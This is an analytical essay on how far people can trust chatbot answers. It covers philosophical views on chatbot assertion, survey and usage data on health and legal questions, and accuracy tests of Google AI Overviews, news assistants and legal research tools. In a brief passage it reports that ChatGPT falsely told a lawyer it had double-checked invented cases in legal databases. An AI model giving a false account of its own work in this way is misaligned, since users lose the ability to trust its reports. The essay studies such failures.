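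Almotahari argues on moral grounds that chatbots cannot assert anything. In a cooperative conversation, he says, speakers respect their listeners, meaning that they give proper weight to what the listener is trying to find out. When one partner in a joint activity respects the other, the other owes respect in return. We owe chatbots no such respect, so they can't be respecting us, which means they are not cooperative speakers and cannot assert. The argument depends on the claim that nothing can take a listener's goals into account without acquiring moral standing. Almotahari defends this claim, but anyone who thinks a well-designed program could serve its users' goals without being owed anything will reject it.

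A third group of philosophers thinks that users are playing a kind of make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful", like a doll that children treat as a baby. He reinterprets a story about ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded, but Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death.

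This is a kinder and probably more accurate picture of most users, but even if it is right, they have little protection from false answers. Mallory himself insists that people learn real facts through this make-believe. Someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, when a film starts may only be pretending that Siri speaks, but they will still go to the cinema at the time it gives, and will miss the film if that time is wrong. Williams and Bayne also object that Mallory treats chatbots like pocket calculators, when chatbots are much closer to real speakers.

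Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater take a harsher view in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide it. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They dislike the term "hallucination" because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process generates its true and false sentences.

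Magnus similarly argues that a chatbot has a model of what people write but not of the world they write about. An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues seems to contradict him. They trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text mixes Othello games with everything else, including discussions of Shakespeare's play, so any model of the board is embedded in a model of discourse and easily disrupted. His reply explains why chatbots make strange mistakes, but it doesn't show that they have no model of the world. Butlin and Viebahn, who deny that chatbots make assertions, accept that models trained further for correctness may have the function of describing things accurately, so the charge of indifference fits a base model better than a finished product.

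### Why the usual checks on sources fail

Users have to decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer even if nobody settles what chatbots are doing. Magnus describes five methods people use to judge other sources, many of them developed for claims found online.

One way to judge a claim is to ask whether its source has authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can have none, because it may produce what looks like a quotation or a reference without consulting any source. In a 2023 court case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real. It answered that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of doing.

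People judge writers by their style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a language model can pick up the style without the physics. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that models will generally preserve such patterns of expression better than information about who made a claim, where it came from and what counts against it.

Readers can sometimes reject a chatbot's answer by judging its content, but they can't rely on the same method to accept one. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science. ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name alone showed that this was wrong. But a plausible answer from a chatbot is harder to accept than one from a person, because it may be only a guess.

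Another way to judge a source is to test it on something you already know. If a guidebook is right about your own city, you may trust it about the next one, because it would be a coincidence if it were accurate only about the places you know. But ChatGPT gave Magnus a good account of a well-known argument and then got the closely related thesis badly wrong. Worse, when asked about the thesis directly, it had replied only that it had no information, but after discussing the argument it produced several paragraphs on the thesis.

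The remaining method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking the same chatbot twice, or asking two chatbots, adds little. Comparing a chatbot's answer with other kinds of source does work, but he asks why anyone would then consult the chatbot at all.

Magnus drew his examples from ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the web. Retrieval has weakened some of his objections, because a system that links to its sources lets users judge their authority and can save them time finding sources. However, earlier work cited in *Lighthouse* (2026) found that citations can raise trust even when they are random. Tests by Kalai and colleagues also showed that asking twice is more useful than Magnus allows, though a model can repeat the same mistake.

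### Thermometers and track records

People rightly believe a thermometer even though it has no beliefs, cannot be sincere and doesn't care whether it is right. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it shows that an item is out of stock. If a machine needs only to be reliable to deserve trust, most of the usual grounds for trust that chatbots lack no longer matter, and neither does the dispute about assertion.

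This reply has theoretical support. Ernest Sosa, whom Mallory quotes, treats an instrument's readings as answers to questions and calls the instrument reliable if it would tend to answer them correctly. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, likewise hold that an AI system need not understand the truth as long as it reliably tracks it. Even Almotahari allows that a chatbot might pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does. People can learn the time from a clock even though it doesn't tell them the time in the sense that a person would.

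I think this reply succeeds against anyone who says that people can never reasonably believe a chatbot because it isn't sincere.

 But it shifts the burden to the track record, and users have to know that record for their own kind of question.

People can easily judge whether to trust a thermometer. It answers one kind of question, its errors are usually small, and a faulty one soon gives readings that don't match the weather or another thermometer. Experts also understand how it works and can vouch for it. Heersmink and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, describe a gap in responsibility for chatbots, in which no expert can currently give that kind of general assurance because even experts can't fully explain why a given question produces a given answer.

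A chatbot answers almost any question, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95 percent of 1,000 medicine questions. It gets 891 of the 900 questions about common drugs right, or 99 percent, but only 59 of the 100 about rare drugs. Someone who relies on the overall figure when asking about a rare drug will expect a 5 percent risk of error, when the real risk is 41 percent. Fricker's point about friends, music and politics also applies to machines. Magnus adds that accuracy also varies with the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, and that companies keep changing their models, so an accuracy figure from last year may no longer apply.

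Personal experience only partly shows users whether a chatbot is reliable. Someone who asks for a recipe can test it that evening, but someone who asks whether a mole looks harmless may not find out for years if the answer was right. People are also least able to spot errors in the subjects they know least about, which are often the ones they ask about. A user can therefore come to trust a chatbot because it answered easily checked questions well, and then rely on it for questions whose answers are hard to check.

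Hardly anyone checks a pharmacist's record, but examiners and licensing bodies have checked it for them, and the licence covers the kind of question that customers ask. Published accuracy tests could serve a similar purpose for chatbots if they reported results by subject and type of question, kept up with new versions, and reached the people asking. Heersmink and colleagues would also like chatbots to show their sources and how likely each answer is to be right, though they accept that this would interrupt the conversation that makes chatbots pleasant to use.

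A chatbot's record of accuracy may not be enough to justify a definite answer to some questions. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, imagines a citizen asking a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. He argues that the chatbot is not entitled to a flat yes or no unless there are grounds that an auditor can check and the public can dispute. Without them, it should answer "undetermined", however often it has been right before. This requirement makes sense for a public accusation, because the accused has a stake in the reasons as well as the verdict. It is less convincing for questions about the temperature or a medicine dose, where the person mainly needs the right number.

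## Surveys and usage records: who asks, who trusts and who checks

Surveys and usage records cover what people ask chatbots better than what they do with the answers. Most of the large counts come from the companies that sell the chatbots.

### How many people ask

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include users of OpenAI products other than ChatGPT. A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Adding the two figures would double-count anyone who uses both products. A monthly count also includes people who opened the app only once that month. Neither figure is meant to count people who see an AI Overview above their search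 results without choosing to consult an AI system.

Most of these people probably don't use the models that do best in accuracy tests. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted just over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in eighteen. According to Rijo, free Gemini accounts lost access to the Flash and Pro models on 9 October and now have only Flash-Lite. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience test, but consumers need a paid plan to use Argon, and Google at first released Carbon only to trusted cybersecurity defenders. Estimates based on the best models' error rates may therefore understate how many false answers the public receives.

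People use chatbots for many things besides asking questions. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1 percent, while writing has fallen from 34 to 21 percent since July 2024, according to OpenAI data in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). People are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT create something or carry out a task. Outside work, requests for information and explanations are still the largest category, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026).

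### Health questions

In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people did so each day. At least 200 million people therefore asked each week, on an average of one or two days each. By July, the weekly figure had risen to more than 300 million, according to an OpenAI statement reported in IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). Some of the increase must reflect growth in ChatGPT's total users.

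OpenAI also put healthcare at more than 5 percent of all ChatGPT messages, or billions of messages a week. If 1 percent of answers are false, every billion answers include 10 million false ones. But not every message is a medical question. Between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week concern health insurance, and a single conversation may include several follow-ups and a thank-you.

OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a help to people who can't easily reach a doctor. It found that seven in ten health conversations in the US took place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8am to 5pm. That share is less striking than it sounds, because 62.5 percent would fall outside those hours if people asked at a steady rate around the clock. If they asked steadily but only between 7am and 11pm, the figure would be 44 percent, so the data do suggest extra use in the evening or at night. OpenAI also counted about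 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the US more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. That is few compared with the billions sent worldwide, and it doesn't show that most people who ask about their health have nowhere else to turn.

Microsoft has published a more detailed account of what people ask. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which later appeared in *Nature Health*, analyzes a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, from January 2026. The sample was global, with about 22 percent from the United States, and excluded business and school accounts. Software removed names and other identifying details, and a language model then briefly summarized each conversation. A classifier sorted the conversations into 12 categories by what the user wanted. No researcher read the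 original conversations in the main sample, but clinical scientists checked the classifier against a separate set they had labeled by hand and found that it agreed with them.

Just over 40 percent of the conversations were about general health information. Nearly one in five involved the symptoms, test results or condition of the user or someone they were asking for. Among questions about symptoms, a third were about new or unexpected ones, 13 percent were requests to explain laboratory or scan results, and 7 percent were about the safety of medicines. One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions was on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an aging parent. In those cases, the user may not know enough about the patient to give the chatbot the right details.

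The true share of personal questions may be higher. Someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be a student or a patient who has just started taking it. When the conversation didn't make clear which, the classifier filed the question under general information. January may also be unusual because of New Year's resolutions about diet and exercise. The bigger limitation, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge, is that the records don't show how people understood the answers or whether they later saw a doctor.

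### Why the health figures differ

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* project obtained conversations from users instead of from a company. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model classified the user's side of each conversation under one of 28 main subjects. Health was the most common, at 10.2 percent.

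This is about twice OpenAI's share, but the two figures measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage records | ChatGPT messages worldwide about healthcare | More than 5% |
| Rutgers University | US conversations mainly about health | 10.2% |
| Rutgers University | US conversations about health, including emotional support | 22% |
| Rutgers University | Panel members with at least one conversation partly or mainly about health | 49% |
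| OpenAI, survey | US adults who say they used AI for health in the past three months | 60% |

Counting messages rather than conversations gives more weight to long conversations. If a programmer sends 60 messages about a software bug in one conversation and one about a headache in another, less than 2 percent of her messages but half of her conversations are about health. The definition of health matters even more. The Rutgers share doubles when a classifier looks for any health conversation, including emotional support, instead of choosing one main subject.

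The survey result, 60 percent in three months, is the hardest to reconcile with the others. OpenAI attributes it to "adults in the US", but Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the survey used in the company's report as a survey of ChatGPT users. If both refer to the same survey, it provides little information about adults who don't use ChatGPT. Everyone in the Rutgers panel used ChatGPT, yet only about half had a health conversation in the period studied. The survey covered all AI tools, so the result could include people who used Gemini or read an AI Overview. Even so, 60 percent is probably too high for all US adults.

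The Rutgers panel has its own bias, because people who agree to share their conversations may care less about privacy than other users, or may avoid embarrassing subjects while sharing. It also covers only ChatGPT. The research firm Comscore, whose figures Rijo reports, estimated that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven AI assistants fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, though it didn't disclose the size of its panel.

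The wording of a survey question can change the result just as much. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* states, without naming the survey, that 73 percent of patients rely primarily on doctors for health information, while 16 percent use AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash and then sees a doctor could truthfully report both using AI for her health and relying mainly on her doctor.

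### Legal, political and school questions

Usage records give a less precise picture of legal questions. Rutgers University groups politics, government and law together, and this group accounts for 7.8 percent of conversations. In 53 percent of these, people asked about their own taxes, benefits, official papers or legal situation. These personal questions make up about 4 percent of all conversations, or roughly 140,000 in the Rutgers data. Only some of them are requests for legal advice, but a wrong answer to many of these "political" questions can directly harm the person asking. For example, someone who believes a false deadline for a benefit claim may lose the money.

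Another 43 percent of the political conversations, or a little over 3 percent of all conversations, were about society at large. The number of these conversations rises and falls with the news. A false answer in one may change someone's opinion without causing a measurable loss. Questions about schoolwork follow the school calendar, climbing in late August and falling by half over the winter break.

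These shares can't be used to rank the subjects by harm. Health questions are more than twice as common as personal legal and tax questions, but the records don't include error rates for either, and the average loss from a wrong answer could differ by a much larger factor.

### How often people check

Few users challenge what ChatGPT tells them about politics. *The elusive verification*, an October 2026 working paper from the Rutgers University project, reports that only 19 percent of political conversations contained any reaction to an answer. Users asked for evidence in 0.22 percent of all political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent. When users did dispute an answer, in 80 percent of cases they mostly asserted a view they already held.

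This supports the prediction from Levine's truth-default theory that people become suspicious when an answer conflicts with something they think they know. But users who dispute an answer may themselves be wrong.

The Rutgers figures can't measure all checking, because someone who opens a cited page, searches the web in another tab or phones a friend may never mention it to ChatGPT. If only one check in twenty appeared in the conversation, the true rate would be up to about 12 percent of political conversations, instead of at most 0.6 percent. Nobody can tell from the transcripts which is closer. The figures also cover only politics, and people may be more careful about a medicine dose than about a senator's voting record.

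Surveys can ask about checking that happens outside the chat, but they depend on people's memories and honesty. Someone who once spent an evening looking up a frightening diagnosis may remember that and say he "usually" checks, even though he accepted the next thirty answers without checking. People may also overstate how often they check because it sounds responsible. A more reliable study would record what people do on their screens and then ask the same people how often they checked.

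Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, report that evidence is limited on how people evaluate chatbot answers in practice, particularly for health. They gave 15 people a chatbot and asked each to think aloud while dealing with two imagined health problems, such as migraines or high blood pressure. Thinking aloud can reveal doubts that people never type. But results from 15 volunteers can't show how often the public doubts or checks chatbot answers, and people who know researchers are watching may check more than they would at home.

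Survey questions about trust don't fill the gap, because they don't measure b, the share of false answers that people believe. A man who tells a pollster that he distrusts AI may still inflate his tires to the pressure a chatbot gives him, while a woman who says she trusts it may look up every dose before giving her child medicine.

### From asking to acting

Usage records give little evidence of whether people act on answers. In one case OpenAI describes, Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost some of her vision. The family blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A blood pressure reading confirmed the danger, and her mother went to hospital. She has since recovered 95 percent of the vision in the affected eye. The case is evidence that people make serious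 decisions on a chatbot's advice, and that this can help them. But companies choose which stories to publish, and a report of this kind is unlikely to include a patient who stayed home because ChatGPT wrongly attributed the symptoms to tiredness.

Some evidence also suggests that people sometimes look up their symptoms instead of seeing a doctor. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Heumann and Steinhubl in which increases in web searches for symptoms predicted decreases in outpatient visits for the same complaints. That research concerned search engines and doesn't establish why the visits fell. Some people may have been correctly reassured and avoided an unnecessary appointment, while others may have stayed away when they needed care.

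Following the same people over time would help separate these possibilities. Breda and colleagues did part of this with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, who discussed their symptoms with an experimental chatbot. The researchers asked them about any diagnosis from a healthcare provider at the start and again two weeks later. Only 1,228, or 9 percent, reported one. Some of the others may have recovered, seen a doctor without getting a diagnosis, or ignored the survey, so the figure doesn't show that the chatbot kept them from seeing a doctor. To find out whether a false answer kept someone from getting care, researchers would also have to ask what that person had planned to do before the conversation.

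## Accuracy tests of AI search and legal research tools

Accuracy tests estimate how many AI answers are false, which usage records can't show. When a system links to its sources, testers can also check whether those sources support its answer.

### AI Overviews on factual questions

In April 2026 the New York Times published a test of Google's AI Overviews that Oumi, an AI startup, had run at its request. Oumi's software entered all 4,326 questions from the SimpleQA test into Google in two rounds, months apart. It took a screenshot of each overview and copied the passages that the overview linked to. One language model compared the overview with the known answer. A second model, which Oumi had built for the purpose, checked every claim in the overview against the linked passages.

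In October 2025, when the overviews ran on Gemini 2, 85 percent of them gave the right answer. In February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3, 91 percent did. But the linked pages failed to fully support 37 percent of the correct answers in October and 56 percent in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Multiplying these figures gives the results per 100 overviews:

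| Per 100 overviews | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported by the links | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

The answers became more accurate but harder to check. A reader who rejected every overview that its links didn't fully support would have thrown out 31 correct answers in every 100 in October and 51 in every 100 in February.

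However, Oumi tested support more strictly than correctness. It judged correctness only on the question asked, but support on everything in the overview. One unsupported detail made the whole overview count as ungrounded, even if a link confirmed the answer. The ungrounded share could therefore have risen partly because newer overviews contained more claims. The links supported 67 percent of individual claims in February. Oumi calls the other third hallucinated, but a claim can be true even if the linked passage doesn't contain it. Google's model may also have used other parts of the linked page, or pages it didn't cite.

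When a test checks only the answer to the question asked, an AI overview can count as correct and still contain a false detail. In an example from Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, Google gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death.

Some of the wrong answers linked to a page that showed they were wrong. In one example described by The Decoder, Google's overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member. When asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. The linked sources were less help in checking the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 and cited a Facebook post, a travel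 blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

Facebook was the second most common of the 5,380 sources that Google cited, and Reddit was the fourth. The Decoder reports that Google cited Facebook in 7 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones, so a Facebook link is only slight evidence that an answer is wrong.

### Objections to the test

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Other critics questioned using AI to grade AI.

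The objection about errors in SimpleQA has some merit. Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. That difference is small as a change in accuracy, but it would be a third of a 9 percent error rate.

Using an AI grader is less of a problem for judging correctness than for judging support. Comparing an overview with a known answer, such as a year, is fairly easy, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes more judgment. Oumi checked its grader by hand on only 25 accurate overviews, finding no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. Oumi also sells the technology behind the grader, so an independent check would be valuable. But both rounds used the same kind of grading, so grading errors alone are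 unlikely to have produced the rise from 37 to 56 percent.

Google's strongest objection is that people don't search for SimpleQA questions. OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which makes them harder than average. But each has a short, settled answer that a search engine can often find. An ordinary search such as "why is my knee swollen" has several possible answers, and the right one depends on facts that Google doesn't have. The error rate on ordinary searches could therefore be lower or higher than 9 percent.

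The test also had no comparison source. The Decoder points out that it doesn't show whether the same people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes.

### The hourly estimate

An extract from the New York Times article in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* gives the study's best-known figure, "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The calculation starts from the more than 5 trillion searches that Google handles each year. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is about 51 million.

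That result holds only if every search shows an AI Overview and the questions are as hard as those in SimpleQA. Many searches don't show one. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half do and gets 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour. His 50 percent is an assumption, not a measurement, so it is worth seeing how much the result depends on it. The 20 percent share and the 3 percent error rate below are also only for illustration:

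| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers per hour at a 9% error rate | At a 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 9 million |
| 20% | 10 million | 3 million |

Even the lowest figure comes to about 80 million wrong answers a day, so the estimate is good evidence that false answers are common in absolute terms. It does not reliably establish the exact number, and it does not measure harm.

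### Health summaries

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of health advice in Google's AI Overviews, after charities and health professionals had raised concerns. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists told the newspaper that this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase the risk of dying from the disease, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The risk arises because the wrong diet could leave a patient unable to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*.

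Another search was for the normal range of liver blood tests. The overview gave a mass of numbers but did not adjust them for the patient's sex, age or ethnicity. Suppose the upper limit for one liver enzyme is 35 for women and 50 for men, and the overview gives only 50. A woman with a result of 45 would think it was normal and might skip a follow-up appointment. A grader with an answer key could mark the overview correct because 50 is the right limit for men, but the answer is still false for her because it omits the limit for women.

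Google maintained that its overviews were "helpful" and "reliable", but ten days after the first story, Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that the company had removed some of them. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), Google withdrew the summaries for certain searches about liver tests. It removed them only for specific phrases that had been flagged and left overviews on for other health searches, so someone who words the same question differently may still get a summary with the same fault.

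The Guardian's examples can't show how often health overviews are wrong, because the newspaper looked where experts already suspected problems. Its point was that the errors could harm patients, which it could make without finding someone who had been injured. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also describes possible harm to patients.

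### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on the news in 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the search chatbot Perplexity 30 questions from the public, including "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting.

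They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included missing links and links to pages that don't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20 percent, and this figure, rather than the 45 percent, is the closest to a rate of false answers.

Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. Nearly all of the gap came from sourcing. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72 percent of answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18 and 22 percent.

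Many of the errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV succeeded him, three of the assistants still named Francis as pope in at least one answer. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. Asked about bird flu, Copilot described a vaccine trial as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as a serious source on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, much as AI Overviews had treated an Onion article about eating rocks.

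The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in an earlier BBC study. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

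Some features of the study probably raised the error count. The journalists worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants used, and broadcasters have an interest in showing that chatbots misuse it. Each question also began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material, such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few members of the public would add. An assistant might give a worse answer than usual if it ignored a better source to comply. Results also varied widely by question. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

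BBC journalists found significant problems in 51 percent of 362 answers from December 2024 and in 37 percent of 237 answers from the 2025 round. That drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31 to 25 percent, and chance could explain a difference of that size in samples this small. The BBC used some paid versions in the first round and only free ones in the second, so the products may have improved more than the figures suggest.

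No one seems to have repeated the October 2025 test in full in 2026. When the EBU called for stricter AI rules in July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results. The same article reports that 10 percent of people use chatbots for news, up from 7 percent in the survey the EBU used a year earlier.

Errors in AI news summaries can also reduce trust in the news organization that reported the story, even though it didn't make them. In separate BBC research that the EBU cites, 42 percent of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

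NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ordinary search engines as well as chatbots, unlike the EBU. Their questions were based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Someone who asks this kind of question may therefore be less likely to read a falsehood presented as fact after switching from a search engine to a chatbot. State propaganda is a special case, though, because fact-checkers have often already written about it.

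### Legal research tools in 2024

Lawyers depend on sources more than most web users because a legal argument needs the support of a statute or an earlier case. The two largest legal research companies in the United States, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), sell AI tools that retrieve documents from their own databases. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

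Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, using 202 questions they wrote or collected. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so that they couldn't later keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

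The researchers graded the answers by hand. They first decided whether an answer was correct, and then whether its citations supported it. Their own example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Grade | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
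| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

This broad use of "hallucinated" includes true statements with the wrong source and false statements whether or not the model made them up. To check the grades for consistency, another grader relabeled 48 of the answers without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 85 percent.

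| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 17% |

OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database, hallucinated in 43 percent of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The commercial tools did better than this general chatbot, but far worse than their makers had claimed. The comparison was somewhat unfair, however, because Magesh and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to guess.

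Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it gave so many incomplete answers. It searched practice guides instead of cases and statutes. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

Westlaw's error rate was higher partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same number of errors per word, about 26 percent of them would have contained at least one error. By this rough calculation, length explains about half the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17 percent and Westlaw's 33 percent.

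The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, so the trick questions didn't inflate the error rates. The tools did worse on the kinds of questions lawyers ask in practice.

### Newer tests of legal tools

The 17 to 33 percent range comes from tests that Magesh and colleagues ran between March and May 2024. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released its CoCounsel research tool that August. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes these releases and advises readers to treat the old figures with caution. People still quote the range as if it were current, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* did in June 2026.

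In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published *VLAIR* results comparing ChatGPT and three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. The AI systems scored between 79 and 81 percent for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71 percent, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, while the AI systems took seconds or minutes.

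This is one of the few accuracy tests that compare AI systems with a suitable baseline, in this case lawyers. The AI systems had an error rate of 20 percent, compared with 29 percent for the lawyers. The AI systems' scores fell by 11 points on questions that covered several states, and the lawyers did better in about a third of the question categories, especially those that called for close interpretation. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal tools but cited weaker sources, scoring 70 percent for authority against their average of 76.

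The results are of little use for judging the tools that most American lawyers use, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part. A third large company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. The tests also date from July 2025 (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). More recently, Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, described a Thomson Reuters exercise in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks. Thomson Reuters designed both the product and the tasks, so the exercise can't replace an independent test.

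Some lawyers, and many people without a lawyer, use ordinary chatbots to draft court documents. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name belonged to a different case. About 25 percent of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 but was 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

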